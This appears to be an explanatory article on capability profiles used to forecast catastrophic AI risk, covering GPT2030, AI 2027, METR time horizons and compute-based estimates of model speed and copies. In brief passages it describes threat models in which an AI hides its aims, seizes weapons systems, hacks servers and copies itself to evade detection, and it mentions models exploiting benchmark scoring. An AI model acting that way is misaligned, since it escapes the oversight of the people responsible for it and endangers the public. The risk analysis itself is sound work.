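# Forecasting the capabilities of future frontier AI systems for catastrophic risk scenarios

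## What a capability profile is and why risk scenarios need one

A capability profile lists what someone forecasts or assumes a future AI system can do. It usually covers skills, such as programming, hacking or persuasion, and quantities, such as how fast the system thinks and how many copies can run at once. Most profiles also include a date. People write them mainly to reason about catastrophes: human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or the lasting collapse of infrastructure that societies depend on. The two best-known examples are GPT2030 and the sequence of AI systems in the scenario AI 2027. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published GPT2030 in June 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published AI 2027 in April 2025.

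The question "could AI cause a catastrophe?" is too vague to answer, because "AI" covers everything from a spam filter to a hypothetical system that outperforms every human hacker. A scientist at RAND, an American policy research organisation, wrote in Scientific American that his team ran into this problem when it studied how an AI might wipe out humanity. The team concluded that the AI would need to do four things: adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat (such as the means to launch nuclear weapons), persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after the humans who maintained it were gone. The last three are abilities, and they come in degrees. A model that writes a convincing scam email has some power to persuade, but far less than causing extinction would require. The answer therefore depends on how much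 of each ability we assume the AI has.

A profile fixes those amounts and so splits the open question into two narrower ones. How likely is it that a system with these abilities will exist by a given date? And if one exists, what could it do, or what could people do with it? Write C for "a system with this profile exists by the date" and H for the catastrophe. Then

P(H) ≥ P(C) × P(H | C),

where P(H | C) is the probability of the catastrophe given that the system exists. The sign is "at least" because a less capable system might also do the damage. Someone who gives the system an even chance of existing by 2030, and the catastrophe a one-in-ten chance in that case, has to accept an overall risk of at least 5%. A critic can dispute the one-half or the one-tenth, and it is clear which of them the argument is about.

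In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues that a discussion of AI risk should begin by specifying the level of AI in question. He then asks what a national security adviser should worry about if, in about 2027, a new country of 50 million people appeared somewhere in the world. Each of them would be far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, and would think ten times as fast as we do. His answers include the country's own intentions, terrorists who borrow its talent, a dictator who controls it, and mass unemployment. The adviser can consider these risks without first deciding whether 2027 is the right year.

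A capability profile describes only what a system can do. In AI 2027, the safety team at a fictional company finds that a model called Agent-2 might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself there and evade detection if it ever escaped. This finding doesn't establish whether Agent-2 would try to do so, which a scenario has to address separately.

### Terms

Most profiles describe successors of today's large language models and use that field's units. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, as OpenAI's GPT-4 was in 2023. Such a model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well on very large amounts of data. Running the finished model is called inference. Engineers measure the computation used for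 training and inference in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. AI 2027 gives training figures of about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 and about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.

A copy is one running instance of a model. All copies share the same weights, so a company with spare hardware can start another immediately, whereas raising and educating another expert engineer takes decades. The hardware that trained a model can also run many copies of it, so profiles describe populations of AI workers rather than a single machine.

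A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, such as competition mathematics questions, that researchers use to compare models. Forecasters often predict future benchmark scores, and they usually give a median, which is the value they think the true score is equally likely to be above or below. Steinhardt also gave ranges for his main numbers, from the 25th to the 75th percentile of his expectations, so the true values should fall within them about half the time. He added that his ranges were probably too narrow.

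### The GPT2030 profile

GPT-4's abilities had surprised many people, and the mathematical skill of an earlier model, Minerva, had surprised Steinhardt himself and many competitive forecasters. He wanted to be less surprised by what came next. He therefore asked what a large language model would look like in 2030 if the measured rates of progress continued, with allowance for things that might slow them down or speed them up. His median answer had these parts:

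- Skills: superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics, and at searching large bodies of text for patterns; possibly also at protein engineering.
- Speed: 5 times human thinking speed (range 0.5 to 20 times), which the operator could raise to 125 times by accepting a higher cost for each unit of work.
- Volume of work: the computing power that trained the model would be enough for 1.8 million human-years of work (range 0.4 to 10 million).
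- Shared learning: copies that pool what they learn would take in 2,500 human-years of experience in a day.
- New kinds of data: training on material beyond text and pictures, for example brain scans, telescope images, the structures of molecules and the raw traffic of computer networks, which might give the model an intuitive grasp of fields where people have little.

Steinhardt used "superhuman" loosely. In mathematics, he meant better than most professional mathematicians at proving clearly stated theorems, but not necessarily better than all of them or better at the rest of their work.

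Steinhardt also expected GPT2030 to have weaknesses. It would fail at some tasks that people find easy, and its experiments would still take time and money. It would also lose track on long tasks. His very rough guess was that it could work for several human-equivalent days before someone had to reset or steer it, which at five times human speed means a human check every few hours. He left physical skill off his list of capabilities, and put only a 40% chance on a general-purpose model in 2030 being able to assemble a scale-replica Ferrari by itself. He included persuasion indirectly, reasoning that a model talking with millions of people at once could become far better at manipulation than any con artist if it used those conversations to practise.

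### How it compares with other profiles

Amodei first published his capability profile in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about the benefits of AI that predates his essay on risk. He summed it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The system he describes has every interface available to a person who works remotely, including text, video, and control of a mouse and keyboard. It has no body, but it can direct laboratory equipment and robots through a computer.

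Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a narrower profile in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The second part, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, is about automated AI researchers. He chose that job because people do it entirely on computers, so AI systems could take it over without robots and without mastering every other occupation. He argued that they could then build much stronger systems within about a year.

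The scenario *AI 2027* describes its late-2027 systems in a similar way. In September 2027, a model called Agent-4 surpasses every human at AI research, even when only a single copy runs at human speed. By December, in the branch where the race between companies continues, its successors are much better than the best human at every cognitive task. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, estimates how many copies the leading company could run.

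| Profile | Date | Skills | Speed | Copies | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2030 (Steinhardt) | 2030 | Superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics; uneven elsewhere | 5× human, up to 125× at extra cost | Enough computing power for 1.8 million human-years of work | Several human-equivalent days between resets |
| Country of geniuses (Amodei) | Perhaps 2026, perhaps much later | Above a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | 10× to 100× human | Millions | Tasks of hours, days or weeks, with questions to the employer where necessary |
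| Automated AI researchers (Situational Awareness) | End of 2027 | At or above the best human AI researchers | Soon 10× human, then 100× | About 100 million human-equivalents | The whole research job, day and night |
| Agent-4 and successors (AI 2027) | September to December 2027 | Above all humans at AI research, then at every cognitive task | About 50× human | 300,000 in September; 600,000 to 1 million at the end of the year (Dean) | Much of the company's daily operation, which its human staff can barely follow |

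The profiles differ most in the last column. GPT2030 is a very fast specialist that needs frequent supervision, while the other three can work without it for weeks or indefinitely. Steinhardt named autonomy as a main bottleneck and thought the effects would be larger if the model could run unattended for long periods. For a risk scenario, autonomy matters more than whether the system thinks at 5 or 50 times human speed, because a plan that takes months requires a system that can stay on course that long.

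The figures in the speed column are not directly comparable, because the forecasts assume different speeds for human thought. Steinhardt used 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens. Aschenbrenner used 100 tokens a minute. AI 2027 uses 10 words a second, or roughly 800 tokens a minute. A model that produces 2,500 tokens a minute is therefore 5 times as fast as a person by Steinhardt's measure, 25 times by Aschenbrenner's and about 3 times by AI 2027's.

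Converting everything to tokens also changes the comparison of workforces. Aschenbrenner's 100 million human-equivalents produce about 10 billion tokens a minute, and the 300,000 fast copies of Agent-4 produce about 12 billion, so two profiles that seem to differ three-hundredfold in population have nearly the same output. GPT2030's roughly 1.5 million copies at human speed produce under a billion, less than a tenth as much. Part of that gap exists because Steinhardt counted only the hardware that had trained the model, though he noted that a company could buy or rent more. All of these figures are too rough to read closely. Dean gives both 1 million and 600,000 copies for the end of 2027 in different parts of the same document, and Aschenbrenner wrote that his exact numbers mattered little beyond showing that the idea was plausible.

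### Forecast, assumption and threshold

The same list of abilities can do quite different jobs, and readers often mistake one for another.

A profile used as a forecast is a claim about the world that can turn out wrong. Steinhardt's profile was a forecast, giving his medians for 2030. Each item on his list may have about an even chance, but the chance that one system has all of them can be much lower. The dates in AI 2027 are a different sort of forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median was 2030 for the first big milestone, an AI that can do all the coding work of the best human engineer at an AI company, only faster and more cheaply. The scenario's dates therefore don't imply that the group thought this would probably happen by 2027.

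A writer who uses a profile as an assumption only supposes that a system at least this capable exists. Amodei did this explicitly in 2024. He set timing aside, assumed a system that fit his definition, and wrote about the five to ten years after it arrives. Steinhardt did the same when he turned from forecasting to stories of catastrophe. He added human-level planning to GPT2030, the system he had forecast, and called the result GPT2030++. Events cannot refute an assumption, so critics can fairly object only that the conclusions do not follow from it or that the supposed system is too remote to be worth studying.

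A profile can serve as a threshold that triggers action when a model reaches it. Several AI companies have adopted safety frameworks with commitments of the form "if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place", and they promise to delay a model's release or further development if the protections are not ready. Unlike profiles for other uses, a useful threshold has to name something that evaluators can check on an actual model. "Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" is good enough for a thought experiment, but evaluators can't test for it. The threshold also has to be below the dangerous level, because the protections take time to build.

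Press coverage tends to mix the thought experiment with the forecast. Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's warning that a country of geniuses may be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century, alongside his estimate that powerful AI might arrive in one to two years. A reader can accept the warning and reject the date, because the warning is what the thought experiment's imaginary adviser would write if the country existed, while the date is a forecast. Amodei hedged that forecast, seeing "a decent chance" that powerful AI would arrive within one to two years and a very strong chance that it would arrive within the next few.

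### What the entries rest on

The entries in a profile rest on different kinds of evidence. For programming, mathematics and the length of task a model can finish, forecasters extend trends in test results. They estimate speed, number of copies and shared learning with arithmetic on computing power. Claims about how much AI will speed up AI research, on which the 2027 dates depend, come from simulation models. Researchers can test persuasion in randomised experiments on people, and they can judge hacking from security tests and real attacks. Where measurements are lacking, expert surveys and government scenarios add judgement. Some entries in a profile can therefore be well founded while others are close to guesswork, and sometimes the guesswork is hard to see. Dean labels each part of his forecast by how well founded it is. He calls the part on how a company divides its computing power "a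 best guess not an informed forecast", and the part on copies and speed "uncertain but informed". Yet the number of copies depends directly on a figure from the weaker part, the 6% of its computing power that the company uses to run AI researchers.

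## Trend extrapolation: programming, mathematics and longer tasks

A forecaster fills in the programming and mathematics entries of a capability profile by collecting successive models' results on the same test, calculating how fast the scores are rising, and projecting that rate to the date of the profile. Since 2025, forecasters have also been able to project the length of task a model can finish, which bears on how long it can work without supervision.

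### Zeroth-order and first-order forecasts

Steinhardt thought people tend to forecast AI by taking the best current system and adding whatever improvements feel reasonable. He called this zeroth-order forecasting, after the mathematical term for an approximation that treats a quantity as constant. Such forecasts are too low when a field is moving fast. For GPT2030, he made a first-order forecast, which projects the measured rate of change forward and then adjusts for likely slowdowns or speed-ups.

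The course text *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting* illustrates trend extrapolation with the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. In February 2020, many people who knew that cases were rising still expected the end of March to look much like the middle of February. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so anyone who plotted cases that way and extended the line would have expected far more of them in March. But a forecaster who extended the trend in free intensive-care beds would have expected almost no change, because the beds had not yet begun to fill. Extrapolation therefore only works if the forecaster picks a variable that is already changing.

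### Programming and mathematics in 2023

Steinhardt compared existing models with people on programming tests of increasing difficulty. GPT-4 beat a strong human baseline on new problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. It did less well in the harder contests on another website, Codeforces, but a specialised system called AlphaCode matched the median competitor there. On APPS, a benchmark with still harder problems, AlphaCode solved 7.8% and a newer system, Parsel, solved 25.5%. The median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was that a system would reach 80% on APPS in 2027. Steinhardt thought that score would beat all but the very best human programmers.

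Steinhardt also extrapolated progress in mathematics. Minerva had solved half the problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition questions, outperforming most human competitors. The best score had risen by more than 30 percentage points in a year. At that pace, a model would get from 50% to 92% in under a year and a half. Metaculus forecasters expected 92% by 2025, and their median year for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, was 2028. Steinhardt also saw easy improvements that developers had yet to make, such as reducing arithmetic errors and translating problems into a form that a computer can check. For these reasons, he expected GPT2030 to be better than most professional mathematicians at proving theorems.

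The scores alone don't justify that forecast, because Steinhardt also had to judge what a given score meant in human terms. A high score on contest problems is weak evidence about whether a model can, for example, maintain a large program for a year. The trend also ends as models approach 100%, and the forecaster then has to move to a harder test that has no past results.

### How METR measures a time horizon

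In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, introduced a measure with no built-in ceiling. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on each task. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.
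2. The model attempts the same tasks, six times each, with software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. A program scores the results. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model got a passing score by exploiting the scoring.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

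The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which we can write as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the time horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

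The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be, and an employee who knew the code might need much less time. METR also counts only coherent tasks, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks rather than one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one.

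### The November 2026 measurements

METR has had to keep adding harder tasks. In January 2026, it enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). By May, this set was also too easy for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on a harder set of tasks, adding some that take people far longer and some open-ended ones whose results people have to judge. On tasks with checkable answers, the best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour, and growth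 from that to 27 hours in 20 months means a doubling every 4.2 months. That is close to METR's figure of 3.6, though the two horizons come from different sets of tasks.

A forecaster can turn a doubling time into a date by counting the doublings between the current horizon and a target:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ 27 hours).

A month of skilled work is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings away. Models would reach that length in about 9 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, or in about 18 months if it is 7 months, the pace METR measured from 2019 to early 2025.

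| Target | Doublings from 27 hours | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-week (40 hours) | 0.6 | 2 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| Work-month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months, about September 2027 | 18 months, about June 2028 | 9 months |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months, autumn 2028 | 43 months, mid-2030 | 21 months |

Each extra doubling adds 3.4 months to the gap between the dates predicted under the two assumptions. The choice of assumption makes little difference to the predicted date when AI could do a week's work, but it moves the date for a project that would take one person a year by almost two years.

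Errors in the starting point matter less for distant targets. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If 27 hours were too long by that factor, every date in the table would be later by 1.2 doublings, which is four months at the fast pace and eight at the slow one. An untested possibility is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and could make the doubling time wrong as well.

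### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

The most comprehensive benchmark extrapolation for the end of the decade is Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind and published in September 2025. Epoch AI started with the computing power used to train the largest models, which has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. At that pace, the largest models of 2030 will be trained with about 1,000 times as much computing power as those of 2025. Epoch AI then examined whether developers could obtain the money, chips, electricity and data this would require, and found no single compelling reason why the trend should stop before 2030.

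To get from computing power to abilities, Epoch AI argues that once models begin to improve at a task as developers scale them up, further scaling tends to bring predictable gains. It therefore extrapolated scores only on benchmarks where models were already improving, and treated the result as a minimum. It declined to predict when AI will match skilled people at every cognitive task, because the benchmarks may leave out the hardest parts of human work.

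Trend extrapolation implies that by 2030 AI will be able to write complex scientific software from a description in ordinary language, help mathematicians turn proof sketches into proofs a computer can check, and answer open-ended questions about biology laboratory procedures. Epoch AI expects AI to help research done at a desk more than research that needs experiments. It thinks drugs produced by AI are unlikely to be approved by 2030, because any drug that passes its trials by then was already in development in 2025.

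Progress in mathematics has already exceeded Epoch AI's forecast. Epoch AI gave "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem" as an example of a task on which scaling had brought little improvement. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that, fourteen months later, Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Because a person contributed, the proof may not count as autonomous, but it is still a much larger advance than the help with formalising proof sketches that Epoch AI expected by 2030. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

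The same has happened to much of the software forecast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) cites AI agents that had written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), projects that would take people weeks or months. The results had flaws, and the agents worked from very precise specifications. The forecast about drugs depends mainly on how long clinical trials take, so faster progress in software doesn't undermine it.

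Epoch AI had warned of this kind of miss in its newsletter *Gradient Updates*. Extrapolation works well for tasks that models can already do to some minimal standard. Where models still fail almost completely, there is no trend to extrapolate, and a forecaster who leaves those tasks out will underestimate progress. A risk scenario may depend on such a task, so a profile built only from existing trends is likely to underestimate some abilities, even when it overestimates others.

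### When the tests run out

A benchmark loses its value for forecasting when models solve nearly all of it. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. She had projected the trend and allowed for some acceleration. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours) for Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after the previous leader, Opus 4.5. The test set contained 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures, METR could hardly distinguish a 10-hour horizon from a 50-hour one.

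Cotra decided that her forecast had been much too low, but the 27 hours that METR measured in November is close to her original median. This doesn't fully confirm her original forecast, because the newer tasks are harder and the two scales may not be comparable.

The obvious remedy is to write longer tasks, which METR has done twice in 2026. Results from a new set of tasks can continue the old trend because the scale is human time, which would be impossible with percentages. But timing people on tasks that take several days is slow and expensive, so more of the human times are estimates. METR (2026) has also proposed measuring money instead of time. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI at improving something. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each further 1% improvement costs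 very roughly $2,500 in human labour. This kind of measure avoids the need for ever longer tasks but requires good data on what people and models achieve at many budgets.

### Tests and real work

METR's original tasks, unlike most jobs, are self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* opens by criticizing the tasks as unrealistic, and METR itself found that models did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged their work as a whole. Part of this gap comes from training. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and is rewarded for those that succeed. This is easiest where a program can check the answer, so models improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark.

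The strongest evidence of a gap between benchmark and real-work time horizons comes from inside the AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with OpenAI and Google data on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the estimates for the same models were 33 times longer than the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times longer than at Google. For the best models of 1 September 2026, Naam estimated a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours. By his ratios, the horizon on real work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

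These ratios are less certain than they look. Naam converted the models' scores on a general index of AI capability into horizons, instead of using horizons METR had measured for them. His critics object to that index and ask how many of the real tasks were impossible. Still, one would expect a large gap given METR's own warnings.

The 33-fold gap in level is five doublings, so if real-work horizons grew as fast as METR's, they would be 18 months behind. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends at very different levels, though with less robust data. Naam, however, found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. Four months is a short period, but if that pattern continues, the delay will keep growing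 and the dates in the table above will be far too early for ordinary office work.

The new judgement tasks give mixed evidence. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Test design has improved, however, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish.

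Benchmark trends are better evidence for some entries in a capability profile than for others. Proving theorems and breaking into computers resemble the benchmark tasks, because it is clear whether a proof is correct or an attack has worked. METR's trend is poor evidence about whether an AI could secretly run an organisation for a year, because that involves vague goals and delayed feedback.

### Half the time and nearly always

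Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time, and the horizon at higher reliability is much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), on the forum LessWrong, relays METR's figures for GPT-5, which are 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. Extending the fitted curve through those two points gives about half a minute at 99%, though this is only a rough indication. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

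METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and it expects the same at higher reliability levels. If so, later models will reach today's 50% horizon at higher reliability after a roughly fixed delay. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 2.5 doublings below its 50% horizon, a gap of nine months at the current pace. By the same curve, its 99% horizon was about eight doublings below its 50% horizon, a gap of two and a half years at the current pace and nearly five years at the older, slower pace.

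The reliability a catastrophe would require depends on the plan. If a plan has ten steps that each succeed 80% of the time, all ten succeed in only 11% of cases, compared with 90% of cases if each step succeeds 99% of the time. Someone who can see a failure and try again needs much less reliability. But on some tasks, more attempts may achieve nothing. In METR's runs, GPT-5 failed every attempt at a third of the tasks near its horizon.

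### Exponential, faster or slower

An exponential fitted METR's data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date). Since then the doubling time has shortened. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, August 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. If the doubling time keeps falling, growth is faster than exponential, as the forecast behind AI 2027 assumed.

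People have misread short stretches of data in both directions. When GPT-5 appeared, a commenter in tdo's thread argued that its 25-minute horizon at 80% success was strong evidence against AI 2027's curve, which required four hours by the end of 2025. More recent evidence favours acceleration. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

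Others have expected the curve to flatten. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes a paper in which University of Pennsylvania researchers argued that the apparent exponential was an S-curve about to level off. The same day, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on the exponential. This refuted the claim that the levelling off was imminent, but the curve could still flatten later. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, and METR notes that tiny differences in the early data produce wildly different predictions of where the curve ends.

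Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a model can go from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This made some of the earlier growth in time horizons easier. It can't explain the rapid growth since March 2025, because the best models had already passed that range by then, and above it difficulty rises at a nearly constant rate with each doubling of human time.

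### Limits on computing power and data

Trends in computing power have not always continued. *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting* notes that the amount used in the largest AI experiments grew about tenfold a year between 2012 and 2018. Its author would have guessed in early 2022 that this growth would last another four years, but a year later the record amount had only about doubled.

*METR Time Horizons* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the time horizon, which was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It links the faster pace to reinforcement learning. Developers could increase their spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their total spending. Once it is a sizeable share, it can grow only about as fast as the total. *METR Time Horizons* therefore forecast a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not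 appeared by November 2026, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

Data looks like the lesser constraint. Epoch AI expects high-quality human text to become scarce, but thinks developers can fill the gap with other kinds of data and with model-generated text. Reasoning training already relies partly on model-generated text, since the model produces many attempted solutions and learns from the good ones.

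Chips set a firmer limit, and Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of when training runs will reach it. The world's stock of leading AI chips is growing 2.3 times a year, about half as fast as the computing power used in the largest training runs. Those runs can outpace the stock only because each one occupies about 2.5% of it. That share roughly doubles each year, so it would reach 100% in early 2031. The real limit would come sooner, because companies also need chips to serve their customers. After that, training runs could grow no faster than the supply of chips, unless AI found ways to use them better.

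## Calculation from computing power: speed, copies and shared learning

The supply of chips also limits how fast a finished model can think and how many copies of it can run. No benchmark measures these entries in a capability profile, so forecasters calculate them. They divide an amount of computing power by the amount the model needs per token, then compare the resulting number of tokens with the number a person processes in the same time.

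### The human yardstick

Steinhardt looked at several measures of how fast people process words. People read about 300 words a minute, speak about 160 and can follow sped-up recordings at about 400. For thinking, a 2016 study by Korba found a rate of about 380 words a minute when counting the fragments people think in, and about 4,200 when those fragments are expanded into full sentences. Steinhardt chose 380 because most of the other figures were between 300 and 400. At four tokens for every three words, that is about 500 tokens a minute.

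If people instead think at 4,200 words a minute, they are more than twice as fast as GPT2030, not five times slower. Steinhardt also suspected that two tokens per word might be more realistic, which would reduce "five times human speed" to about 3.3 times.

A model's words also aren't equivalent to a person's thoughts. Some of what a model produces is finished code or an argument with references, which a person would need much longer to write. But models are wordy, so each word conveys less. Steinhardt therefore described GPT2030 as a "sped-up worker" with an odd mix of skills, and warned against picturing it as a sped-up human.

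### How fast one copy runs

In April 2023, Steinhardt's collaborator Lev McKinney timed several models as they counted up from one. GPT-4 produced 493 tokens a minute, almost exactly the human rate used for comparison, and the smaller GPT-3.5-turbo produced 1,641. In one family of open models, a model ten times larger ran about four times slower.

Future models would be larger, which would slow them down, but they would also run on better chips and software. After studying the data for more than ten hours, Steinhardt was still very unsure which effect would be larger. His median estimate was five times human speed, or about 42 tokens a second, and his interquartile range was 0.5 to 20 times human speed. He chose five partly because he thought anything faster would bring little practical benefit.

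That reason no longer holds. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* explains that 10 tokens a second once seemed enough because people can't read much faster. Models now reason at length before they answer and work through long chains of steps, so slow ones keep users waiting. When Dean estimated how much OpenAI's staff used the company's own models in 2024, he assumed 100 tokens a second, which is already 12 times human speed by Steinhardt's measure.

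### Trading copies for speed

Engineers can make one copy faster by spreading it over more chips, but the chips then do less work in total. Steinhardt had worked out the price in *How Fast Can We Perform a Forward Pass?* (2022). To produce a token, a model multiplies its input by a long series of matrices, and each multiplication has to wait for the one before. Engineers cut each matrix into square blocks, put one block on each chip, and process many users' inputs together as a batch. Suppose they shrink both the width of the blocks and the size of the batch by a factor k:

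- The arithmetic on each chip falls by k³, because it is proportional to the block's height, its width and the size of the batch.
- The data that each chip has to move falls by only k², because each set of numbers has two of those three dimensions.
- Moving the data now takes longer than the arithmetic. Each step therefore finishes k² times sooner, and the chip does useful arithmetic for only 1/k of the time.

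The hardware that runs k³ copies at ordinary speed can instead run one copy k² times as fast, but total throughput falls by a factor of k. With k = 5, an operator replaces 125 copies, each at 5 times human speed, with a single copy at 125 times human speed. Total token output falls from that of 625 people to that of 125.

The trade-off stops working when fixed delays make up most of the time per token. Starting a calculation and passing a message between chips each take some time, however small the job is. Steinhardt put these delays at one or two microseconds per multiplication and thought a 100-fold speed-up was feasible in theory. Epoch AI later examined the delays in more detail and concluded that they are the main reason companies don't serve models much faster. On a common Nvidia server, a standard operation that combines results from several chips takes at least 30 microseconds. A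 model that needs 160 such operations per token would therefore wait at least 4.8 milliseconds for each one. This limits it to about 210 tokens a second, or 25 times human speed, however many chips it uses. To run at 125 times human speed, it would have to finish each token in under a millisecond.

Better engineering can raise this cap. Speculative decoding, in which the large model checks several drafted tokens at once, can double the speed at no extra cost. Faster memory also helps, but by Epoch AI's rough rule, speed rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its memory), so doubling the speed takes eight times the bandwidth.

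Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026) report that AI companies already sell "fast modes" at premium prices, and that OpenAI and others are evaluating chips that give up throughput for speed.

### The hardware calculation in AI 2027

Dean approached the same trade-off through memory. He imagined 1,000 specialised chips of 2027, each with 17.8 terabytes of memory and able to read 720 terabytes a second, running a model with 10 trillion parameters, or weights. The weights take up 5 terabytes. Each copy also needs about 25 gigabytes of its own for the KV cache. *All About Transformer Inference* describes this as a store of intermediate results for the text so far, which saves the model from processing the whole text again for every new token.

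For each new token, the chips have to read the weights and the caches. Copies that run together as a batch can share one reading of the weights. Dean calculated two extremes:

| | Most copies | Fastest copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips holding one set of weights | 1 | 10 |
| Copies sharing that set | 440 | 10 |
| Total copies on 1,000 chips | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Data read for each step | 16 terabytes | 5.3 terabytes |
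| Speed of each copy | 45 tokens a second | 1,350 tokens a second |
| Throughput | 19.8 million tokens a second | 1.35 million tokens a second |

A 30-fold gain in speed reduces throughput about 15-fold, whereas Steinhardt's rule predicts a reduction of only 5.5-fold. Most of the loss comes from reading the 5 terabytes of weights, because 440 copies share each reading in the first column and only 10 share it in the second. Memory also limits the first column to 440 copies, since another cache would not fit on the chip. At the other extreme, spreading the model over still more chips would add delays from communication between them.

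For early 2027, Dean forecast 300,000 copies, each running at 230 tokens a second, on 4,000 of these chips. His formulas give exactly that result if every four chips hold one set of weights shared by 300 copies. Each copy is then five times as fast as at the extreme with the most copies, and total output is only 13% lower.

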